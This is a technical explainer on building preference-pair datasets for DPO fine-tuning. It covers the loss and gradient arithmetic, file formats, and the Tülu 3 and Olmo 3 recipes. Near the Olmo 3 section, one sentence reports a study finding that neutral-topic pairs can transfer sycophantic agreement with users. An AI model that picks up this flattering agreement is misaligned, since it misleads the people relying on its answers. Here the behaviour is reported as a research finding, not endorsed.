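# Preference-Pair Datasets for Fine-Tuning Language Models: What the Data Must Satisfy and How Negative Examples Go Wrong

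## What a preference pair is and how the loss uses it

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked better than the other. For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" the *preferred* response might be "The capital is Canberra." and the *rejected* one "The capital is Sydney." (Many papers and file formats say "chosen" instead of "preferred".) Developers collect thousands of pairs, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and use them to fine-tune a language model, which means training an already trained model a little more so that its answers become more like the preferred responses. People often find it easier to compare responses than to write them, since picking the better of two summaries takes less skill than writing a good one.

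In the older way of using the pairs, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, until its scores agree with the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs, using a loss (the number that training reduces) computed from the model's own probabilities. Much of what makes a preference dataset work or fail follows from the form of this loss.

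### Tokens, responses and the reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model produces that response 9% of the time.

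Products of many numbers below one shrink very fast, so the calculations use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The three-token response has a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a rise of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. DPO sums the token log-probabilities rather than averaging them, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. A log-probability of −40 is ordinary, since forty tokens with a probability of 0.37 each give about that total.

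Before preference training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses by raising their log-probability. DPO starts training from the resulting model and keeps a frozen copy as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which the loss measures change. Hugging Face's widely used open-source training tool also uses the pre-DPO model as the reference unless the user supplies another (*DPO Trainer*). Because the frozen copy never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once, before training. Lambert recommends this to save memory in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

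### From labels to a loss

A label records only which response won. To get from wins to something a model can maximise, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater picking $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

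$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 98% for a lead of 4. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below depends on that fact.

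The training goal is the usual one in RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses the model produces. It is zero when the model and the reference model assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and beta sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is useful because rewards learned from a limited set of comparisons are reliable only for text similar to the text compared, and because without it the model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

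This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller beta makes the reweighting stronger. If one response has a reward one unit higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 at a beta of 1 and about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1.

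The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran it backwards and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term, the one with $Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone, so the two responses in a pair share it. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, and in the difference the term disappears. Now put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$. Write $\Delta_w$ for the change in the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ since the reference model, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ for the same change in the rejected response $y_l$. The probability of the recorded label becomes $\sigma(m)$, where

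$$m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

A response's *implicit reward* is beta times the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the model being trained. The *margin* $m$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset.

The derivation makes two idealised assumptions. The first is that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which people using a ready-made dataset often cannot verify, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* The second is that the model can take on any distribution over responses, whereas a real network has a fixed set of parameters and learns from a finite number of pairs. The outcome of a given training run therefore has to be determined empirically, not from the algebra alone.

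### One pair in numbers

Rafailov and colleagues use a default beta of 0.1, and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the documentation of a commercial training service, suggests starting with the same value. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so neither log-probability has changed, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, even when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response.

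Now suppose that training could take the model to either of two places:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −30 | −52 | +10 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −44 | −66 | −4 | −24 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

The preferred response ends up about 22,000 times as likely as before in the case where its probability rises, and about 1/55 as likely in the case where both responses' probabilities fall, even though the loss is exactly the same in both cases.

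Both outcomes give the same loss because of how it is calculated. The usual code first subtracts the rejected log-probability from the preferred one in the trained model, which gives −30 + 52 = 22 in one outcome and −44 + 66 = 22 in the other. It then subtracts the same difference in the reference model, which is 2, and multiplies the remaining 20 by beta. The first subtraction keeps only the gap between the two log-probabilities, so a falling loss doesn't show whether the preferred response became more or less likely. To find out, a developer has to track the two log-probabilities separately. Hugging Face's trainer logs both.

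Both probabilities could plausibly fall. The same documentation states that DPO typically widens the margin by lowering the rejected response's probability rather than raising the preferred one's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss can become arbitrarily small, whatever the preferred response's probability. A fall in the preferred response's probability while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement, which a later section covers in detail.

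The margin can also be positive while the model still favours the rejected response. Suppose training moves the log-probability of the preferred response from −60 to −55 and that of the rejected response from −40 to −45. The margin is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1.0, so the pair counts as correct in training logs that score pairs by their implicit rewards. But the model is still about 22,000 times likelier to produce the rejected response, because the margin measures change from the reference model, which strongly favoured that response.

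### The gradient, factor by factor

Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For a single pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-m)\,\Big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big)$$

(In the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, the two responses are swapped inside the sigmoid. The formula in the main text is correct.) Inside the large brackets, the preferred response's term pushes its log-probability up, and the rejected response's term, which has a minus sign, pushes its log-probability down. This downward push is the *negative gradient*. SFT has no equivalent, and most of the problems in later sections start with it.

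The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair according to how well the model already orders it. The weight is 0.5 when training begins. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2.0 and to 0.018 at 4.0, but rises to 0.88 if the model has moved the pair the wrong way, to a margin of −2.0. Training therefore shifts away from pairs the model has already learned and towards pairs it still orders wrongly.

The weight never quite reaches zero, though. For a pair that appears once, with one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Disagreement among raters would create one. If a hundred people judged the same pair and 88 of them picked the preferred response, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of almost exactly 2.0. Beyond that point, increasing the margin would raise the loss on the twelve dissenting labels by more than it lowered the loss on the other 88, so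 training would push the margin back down. A dataset with one label per pair has no such limit on the margin, except to the extent that similar pairs carry opposite labels.

The weight is also the only part of the gradient that depends on the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so its own gradient is zero, and it appears in the formula only inside $m$. Without the weight, it would have no effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues tried an objective without the weight, which simply raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On the task of summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation, which is plausible because a log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep pushing it down indefinitely. Their evidence is sample outputs, not a measured rate,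 but they found the responses so generally meaningless that they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

Beta appears twice, once in front of the brackets and once inside the margin, so descriptions of its effect can sound contradictory. Hugging Face describes beta as controlling the strength of the preference signal, while Thinking Machines calls higher values more conservative. Both are right. At the first step, the coefficient in front of the brackets is 0.05 for a beta of 0.1 and 0.25 for a beta of 0.5, the value Rafailov's team used for summarisation, so the larger beta gives a stronger push. But a margin of 2.0 requires a difference of 20 between the two changes in log-probability at a beta of 0.1, and only 4 at 0.5. The weight therefore shrinks much sooner with the larger beta, and the model stays closer to where it started.

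The loss applies the same beta and the same weight to every token in a pair, so "Canberra" counts no more than the full stop after it. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the isotropic scaling assumption. The gradients of individual tokens still differ in size and direction once they pass through the network.

The probabilities of both responses can fall even though half of the gradient pushes the preferred one up. All tokens share the same parameters, so pushing the rejected response down also moves the preferred one, and this side effect can be larger than the direct push. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) shows that, for a single pair, a very small step raises the margin but can raise or lower the probability of any particular preferred token. Real training mixes many pairs in a batch and uses optimisers that rescale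 each update, so even the result about the margin holds only approximately.

### Shared openings cancel

The two answers about Australia begin with the same three tokens, "The capital is". Suppose the model gives these tokens log-probabilities of −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, and gives "Canberra" −0.9, "Sydney" −0.7, and the full stop −0.1 in both answers. The totals are −2.2 for the preferred response and −2.0 for the rejected one. The opening contributes −1.2 to each total and the full stop contributes −0.1, so both cancel when the loss subtracts one total from the other. The remaining difference of −0.2 comes from the city names.

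The terms for a shared opening cancel exactly, in the gradient as well as the loss. The model predicts each token of the opening from the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, so the upward push from the preferred response and the downward push from the rejected one are equal and opposite. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any pair, all terms before the first differing token drop out, so the pair provides a direct training signal only from that token on.

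The probabilities of the opening can still drift, because they depend on parameters that the later tokens change, but they drift by the same amount in both responses, and the loss does not depend on whether they rise or fall. This limits what a pair can correct. If a model usually answers "Sydney is the capital of Australia," the pair above trains the choice between two words after "The capital is", a position this model rarely reaches, and does not directly train it to start its answer that way. Fodeh and colleagues raise a related concern that if SFT left the model with low confidence in some part of the opening, DPO does nothing directly to increase it.

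After the first difference, matching tokens no longer cancel. The full stop follows "Canberra" in one response and "Sydney" in the other, so the model predicts it from different contexts, and the two gradients need not be equal. This hardly matters for a full stop, but it matters more for the data that Fodeh's team works with. Their models extract structured records from patients' messages or scientific text, and a preferred and a rejected record may differ in a single label. The tokens that decide whether a record is correct make up about 20% of the output in their medical dataset and 13% in their scientific one. Most of the rest is brackets, quotation marks and field names. The earlier the wrong label comes in a record, the more of the matching punctuation takes part in the update.

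### Training on the preferred response alone

A developer with preference pairs could also ignore the rejected responses and run SFT on the preferred ones. The loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which has no rejected response, reference model or shrinking weight. In the worked example, this loss starts at 40, falls to 30 when the preferred response becomes more likely, and rises to 44 when both responses become less likely. The SFT loss therefore differs between these two outcomes, even though the DPO loss is the same. SFT also trains the opening of the response, which cancels out in the DPO loss.

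SFT on preferred responses has no negative gradient. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) count a method as having one if it multiplies the gradient of some response's likelihood by a negative coefficient. DPO does this to every rejected response.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human-labelled dialogues. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the preferred ones, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than their preferred counterparts. Both responses in a pair are an AI assistant's replies to the same person, so a model that learns to write like an assistant makes both more probable.

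Hong and colleagues attribute this to the absence of any penalty in the SFT loss, which slightly overstates the case. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "Canberra" after "The capital is" takes probability from the alternatives, including "Sydney". But this affects every alternative token at that position and doesn't target the rejected response as a whole. Results from one small model on one dataset also can't show how much the lack of a targeted penalty affects answer quality.

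Rafailov and colleagues made a more informative comparison, starting from a model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Further SFT on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement. After DPO on the pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The rejected summaries evidently contributed something. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the negative gradient itself, because DPO, unlike SFT, also weights each pair and uses a reference model.

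### On-policy pairs, and two kinds of distance

The loss has no term for who wrote the responses. A pair is *on-policy* if its responses were sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model), and *off-policy* if people or other models wrote them. The original DPO recipe is to sample both responses from the reference model and have people label them, so the pairs are on-policy at the first training step. But as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge, developers prefer to reuse public datasets, and the responses in those usually come from people or other models.

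Writers use the term "on-policy" differently. Tajwar and colleagues reserve on-policy sampling for methods that draw new responses from the current model throughout training, which excludes DPO on a fixed dataset, regardless of who produced the data. Lambert describes a looser usage from around the end of 2024, when developers called data on-policy if *some* of the responses came from the model being trained and the rest came from a larger pool of other models. On-policy sampling is also independent of the negative gradient. Standard reinforcement learning has both, DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient, and some methods that repeatedly sample from the current model and imitate the best results have only on-policy sampling.

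The *quality gap* of a pair is how much better an outside judge, such as a human rater or a reward model, considers the preferred response than the rejected one. It is easily confused with the margin, but training changes the margin, which depends on the model and starts at zero for every pair, and leaves the quality gap fixed. Suppose a judge scores the responses in one pair 9 and 2 out of 10, and those in another 7 and 6.5. Both pairs start DPO training with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, because the label records only which response won. Lambert lists this equal treatment among DPO's weaknesses, and several variants of the method try to correct it.

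The term "reward margin" adds to the confusion. In training logs, it means the average of $m$, which doesn't measure how much better a judge would find the chosen response. With enough training steps, a model can reach a large margin on a pair whose responses a careful judge would call equally good. Some papers, including *TAB-PO*, also leave beta out of the margin, so the worked pair would have a margin of 20 there instead of 2.0.

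## How pairs are recorded, generated and labelled

A preference dataset is usually a text file with one pair per line, in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Here is the pair about Australia's capital in the format that OpenAI uses for DPO, spread over several lines to make it readable:

```json
{
  "input": {
    "messages": [
      {"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of Australia?"}
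    ],
    "tools": [],
    "parallel_tool_calls": true
  },
  "preferred_output": [
    {"role": "assistant", "content": "The capital is Canberra."}
  ],
  "non_preferred_output": [
    {"role": "assistant", "content": "The capital is Sydney."}
  ]
}
```

The `input` field holds what the two responses share. Its `messages` field contains the prompt, `tools` lists any functions the model may call (a web search, for instance), and `parallel_tool_calls` sets whether it may call several at once. Each response has its own field. Only the names of these two fields show which response is preferred, so a script that swaps them by mistake trains the model to prefer the worse answer, "Sydney".

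OpenAI accepts only text, and only one-turn conversations in which the two outputs are the last assistant message. In its guide's example, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives a high and a low temperature, while the rejected one gives no figures. The `tools` list is empty, so the model cannot look up the weather, and many pairs like this could unintentionally train it to invent figures.

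AWS's *DPO*, the guide to preference training on Amazon's SageMaker service, describes two layouts. One repeats the whole conversation for each response:

```json
{
  "chosen": [
    {"role": "system", "content": "Answer in one sentence."},
    {"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of Australia?"},
    {"role": "assistant", "content": "The capital is Canberra."}
  ],
  "rejected": [
    {"role": "system", "content": "Answer in one sentence."},
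    {"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of Australia?"},
    {"role": "assistant", "content": "The capital is Sydney."}
  ]
}
```

The other layout has plain text fields for `prompt`, `chosen` and `rejected`, with an optional `system` field. A system message contains standing instructions for the whole conversation. In the layout above, AWS requires the system message to come first and to be identical on both sides. The prompts should match too, because the DPO derivation assumes they do. OpenAI's layout stores the prompt once, so it can't differ between the two sides.

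Together AI, another fine-tuning service, uses OpenAI's field names and also accepts pairs with tool calls or written reasoning. Each output must contain exactly one assistant message, so a pair can compare two tool calls, or two answers that follow a tool's result, but not two whole sequences of calls, results and answers. In long-context training with low-rank adapters (a method that trains only a small set of added parameters), each response is limited to half the context, or 16,000 tokens for a 32,000-token model.

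None of these layouts has a field for the size of the quality gap, the judge, or the model that wrote each response. Public datasets often lack this information as well. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025), which compares five popular datasets, notes that only a few preference datasets include human scores, while others record just the winner.

OpenAI's format will remain in use after its original service closes. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down with their base models on 14 January 2027, so a model trained on the last permitted day would run for about a week. AWS and Together AI still document DPO as a current offering. AWS names DPO's beta parameter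 `adam_beta`, although it is unrelated to the Adam optimiser, and allows values from 0.001 to 0.1, whereas OpenAI allows 0 to 2.

### Where the two responses come from

A pair's origin largely determines how its responses differ. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, classify pairs by whether the responses share a source and by how they are labelled. Two responses from one model differ only because sampling is random, so they tend to have similar vocabulary and style, and a reward model picks the better one. Responses from two different models also differ because the models have different habits, and a judge compares them. Other pairs are labelled by a fixed rule that always marks the stronger model's response as preferred, without comparing the two. Any habit peculiar to that model then appears on the preferred side throughout the dataset.

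Huang and Goyal measured these differences on 60,000 prompts. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on its own responses or on those of two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. In the table, "token edits" counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one response into the other. The next column gives the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model, and the quality gap comes from a reward model. The length-corrected win rate is from AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. It was 12.6% before training.

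| Origin | Token edits | Log-probability difference | Quality gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own samples, ranked by reward model | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 22.4% |
| Two Gemma samples, ranked by reward model | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 15.9% |
| Two Mistral samples, ranked by reward model | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 15.5% |
| One Gemma, one Mistral, ranked by reward model | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 14.1% |
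| One Gemma, one Mistral, Gemma always preferred | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 13.3% |

The last two rows use the same responses, but the fixed rule halves the average quality gap. The reward model preferred Mistral's response about 30% of the time, and under the rule those pairs have a negative gap. The Gemma responses also contained more emojis, and this difference showed up in the trained model's output. Huang and Goyal conclude that the fixed rule leaves a model worse than before training. That is a little too strong, because across two Llama models and four measures, scores fell in six of the eight cases and rose in the other two.

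Their comparison also gives an advantage to pairs from a single source. For single-source pairs, they drew five responses per prompt and kept the best and the worst, whereas the mixed pairs had one response from each model and no selection. In a further test, they chose mixed pairs from a larger pool, looking for a large quality gap and few other differences. With Llama-3.2-1B, the win rate for mixed pairs rose from 20.0% to 24.5%, almost level with the 24.8% for the model's own samples under the same selection. With Llama-2-7B, a clear difference remained, with 16.8% for mixed pairs and 22.4% for the model's own samples.

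People can judge responses from any source. HelpSteer, one of the five datasets that Djuhera's team compared, has human ratings, and in the OpenAssistant dataset people also wrote the responses. Replacing a reward model with a person changes the labels but not the texts, so the emojis and extra length remain. These may or may not affect a person's ratings as much as they affect a model's scores.

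Editing one response to produce the other gives the most control over how the two differ. Huang and Goyal cite earlier work in which a strong model revised a rejected response into a preferred one, leaving the two nearly identical apart from the improvement. An edit can also make a response worse, for example by changing only "Canberra" to "Sydney". Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, suggest such deliberate corruptions, along with light human edits of weak models' answers, as a future source of pairs. However, a model that corrects a fact may also polish the style, and an artificial error may be one that the model being trained would never make.

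### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues released UltraFeedback in 2023, and many later pipelines copy its structure. For each of about 64,000 prompts, four models from a varied pool of open and commercial systems each write a response. GPT-4 then rates every response for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.

This produces scored responses, which developers then have to pair. They commonly average each response's ratings, take the response with the highest average as the preferred one, and pick the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Suppose the four averages are 4.75, 4.0, 3.25 and 1.5. The first response is always preferred, but the gap between it and the rejected response can be 0.75, 1.5 or 3.25, and the finished record doesn't show which.

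Four responses to a prompt can form six pairs, so a developer could multiply the number of pairs without writing new prompts or responses. Tülu 3, described next, expanded UltraFeedback this way from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. Average performance stayed about the same, whereas adding pairs with new prompts improved it.

### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its preference data scale up the UltraFeedback recipe:

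1. The developers collected about 271,000 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some came from the SFT data, some from UltraFeedback, and some were new, including prompts with added constraints on the form of the answer.
2. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 22, which included strong ones such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, and had each write a response.
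3. For some prompts they paired a response from Tülu's own SFT model with one from another model. The final mix labels 19,444 pairs, or 7%, as on-policy in this looser sense.
4. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four criteria.
5. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring response became the rejected one.

Geng and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-4o ratings at around $10,000, or less than four cents a pair. They then tried building pairs without the judge or the strong models. Using the same prompts, they had Qwen 2.5 3B write every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. This is a fixed rule like Huang and Goyal's, but the two models belong to the same family, so they probably differ less in style and more in ability. It worked far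 better than Huang and Goyal's rule (a later section gives the results), although neither study tested whether the shared family was the reason.

### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later family of open models, describes one of the most recent preference-tuning stages with public data. Ai2 has released the training data, called Dolci, including each preferred and rejected response.

The family includes Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. For the Think models, Ai2 took 200,000 prompts and applied the size rule in an extreme form. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one. Ai2 did not use an UltraFeedback-style pipeline because that requires a varied pool of models, and few open models with visible reasoning were available. The team filtered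 the preferred responses, for example by removing those that mentioned other developers' models. They did not filter the rejected responses, since a wrong answer may still provide a useful contrast.

The Instruct dataset has 259,922 prompts and combines data from several sources. One part uses the same two Qwen models with their reasoning switched off. Another follows UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first version of this second part, with newer models writing the responses, did no better than the preference data for OLMo 2, Ai2's previous model family. The team suspects that nearly all the responses were so good that they differed too little in quality. They then included responses from weaker models in every set, and always rejected the lowest-scoring response instead of a random lower one. In the example with averages from 4.75 to 1.5, the gap between the chosen and rejected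 responses is then always 3.25.

Another 10,000 pairs come from longer conversations, with additional user turns written by models. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply. If they diverged earlier, one might have the better second reply and the other the better third, and a single label couldn't record both preferences.

Both the judge and the size rule favoured long responses. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred response was at least about 540 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

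A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 51.9 over nine benchmarks before preference training. The average rose to 57.6 with the size rule alone, 57.4 with the judged pairs alone and 60.4 with both. The team describes the two kinds of pair as complementary, but more than two-thirds of the gain from adding judged pairs to the size rule comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

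Pairs from just two models can also improve a model much less. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), five such datasets raised the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by only 0.55 points, against 3.18 for a mixed preference dataset designed for OLMo 2 1B. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the combination used in Olmo 3, raised it by 0.17. The trained model was small and had already been through chat training, so this doesn't contradict Ai2's result, but it makes a single pair of models a risky default. Such pairs may also carry hidden traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs on neutral subjects can pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

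### Choosing the prompts

Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts in the open datasets by task. Requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback and 38% of the Tülu 3 data. Mathematics made up another 17% of the Tülu 3 data. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6% of a dataset.

The subject of a prompt is a poor guide to what the pair will improve. When the Olmo team added more coding prompts, scores on coding benchmarks fell. Their explanation is that the contrast between the responses matters, and a coding prompt doesn't guarantee a useful contrast in coding ability. The best number of pairs also varied by task. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while a competition mathematics score was still rising. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

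Another approach is to filter existing datasets. Djuhera's team scored every pair in the five datasets with a reward model, rated the quality of the prompts, and combined the best pairs into a set called UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

### Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, preference training comes after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The stages affect different skills. For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning.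 The Olmo team also found that reinforcement learning generally worked better from the DPO model than from the SFT model, though this depended on the benchmark.

Leading developers have since moved away from this order. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers and Nathan Lambert, who both worked on Olmo 3, trace the change to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 whose training centred on large-scale reinforcement learning. DPO then began to disappear from the leading published recipes. In several recipes from 2026, developers instead train specialist models with reinforcement learning and merge their skills into one model.

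Lambert suspects that DPO mostly corrects minor flaws left by SFT on other models' outputs, and that developers who generate more of their own data have fewer to correct. Timbers thinks fashion also played a part. No controlled experiment supports either explanation. Lambert still expects DPO to work for teams building a recipe from scratch with limited computing power.

### Single labels instead of pairs

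Some feedback doesn't come in pairs. A user who clicks "thumbs down" has judged only one answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on this kind of data. Each record has a prompt, one response and a label of good or bad, and the good and bad responses can answer different prompts. KTO has no second response's reward to subtract, so it compares the response's implicit reward with a baseline, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. Training pushes the rewards of good responses above the baseline and those of bad responses below it.

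A developer can split a preference pair into one record labelled good and one labelled bad, but the rater only judged which response was better. If both responses are wrong, the split still labels the preferred one good. Converting single labels into pairs works only for prompts that have at least one good and one bad response.

Training on single labels also affects the opening words of a response, where the effects would cancel in a pair whose responses began the same way. For example, a lone record that marks "The capital is Sydney." as bad lowers the probability of "The capital is" as well as "Sydney".

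## Pairs the model would not produce, and why supervised fine-tuning comes first

A preference file can contain pairs of responses that the model being trained would almost never write. A pair is *off-distribution* if both of its responses are improbable under that model. Suppose a model usually answers questions about capitals in one plain sentence, and a pair consists of two rhyming couplets, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney. Each couplet has 30 tokens, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −90 and −95. A 30-token response sampled from the model might have a log-probability of −20, so the model is extremely unlikely to write either couplet, even though the pair is labeled correctly.

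A low total log-probability isn't enough to show that a pair is off-distribution, because any particular long response is rare. Even the response at −20 has a chance of about one in 500 million. A better test is to compare the total with those of similar-length responses that the model writes itself. Off-distribution also differs from off-policy, which only means that the model didn't write the responses. A person can write "The capital is Canberra." and the model may still give that sentence a high probability.

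Developers often deal with off-distribution pairs by running SFT on the preferred responses first and DPO on the pairs afterwards. The argument for this order goes as follows:

1. The DPO loss contains the probabilities of the recorded responses and no others.
2. The reference model enters the loss only through those same responses. The RLHF objective behind DPO averages its KL penalty over whatever the model produces, so it penalises drift towards any response. The DPO loss measures drift only on the recorded pairs.
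3. Probabilities sum to one, so if the recorded responses lose probability overall, other responses must gain it. The loss is the same whichever ones do.
4. When the recorded responses are improbable, nearly everything the model actually writes lies outside the loss.
5. SFT makes the preferred responses, and others like them, more probable before DPO begins. The comparisons then concern text that the model might write.

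Taken literally, the fourth step would rule out every dataset, because no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the responses a model can write. Training still works because the probabilities of similar responses depend on shared parameters and tend to change together. A dataset therefore needs to cover the *kinds* of response the model gives, which is harder to measure than coverage of exact strings.

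### Three responses and one pair

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) illustrates the argument with a prompt that has only three possible responses. The dataset contains one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$, and $y_3$ does not appear in it.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
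| Result of reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the trained model's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference model gives both responses 0.5, so its terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This reaches zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is positive. A model that always answers $y_1$ has a loss of zero, and so does one that answers $y_3$ nine times in ten. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rules out the latter, because the penalty is infinite for any response that the reference model never produces. (The algorithm Xu's team used is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, long the standard choice in RLHF.)

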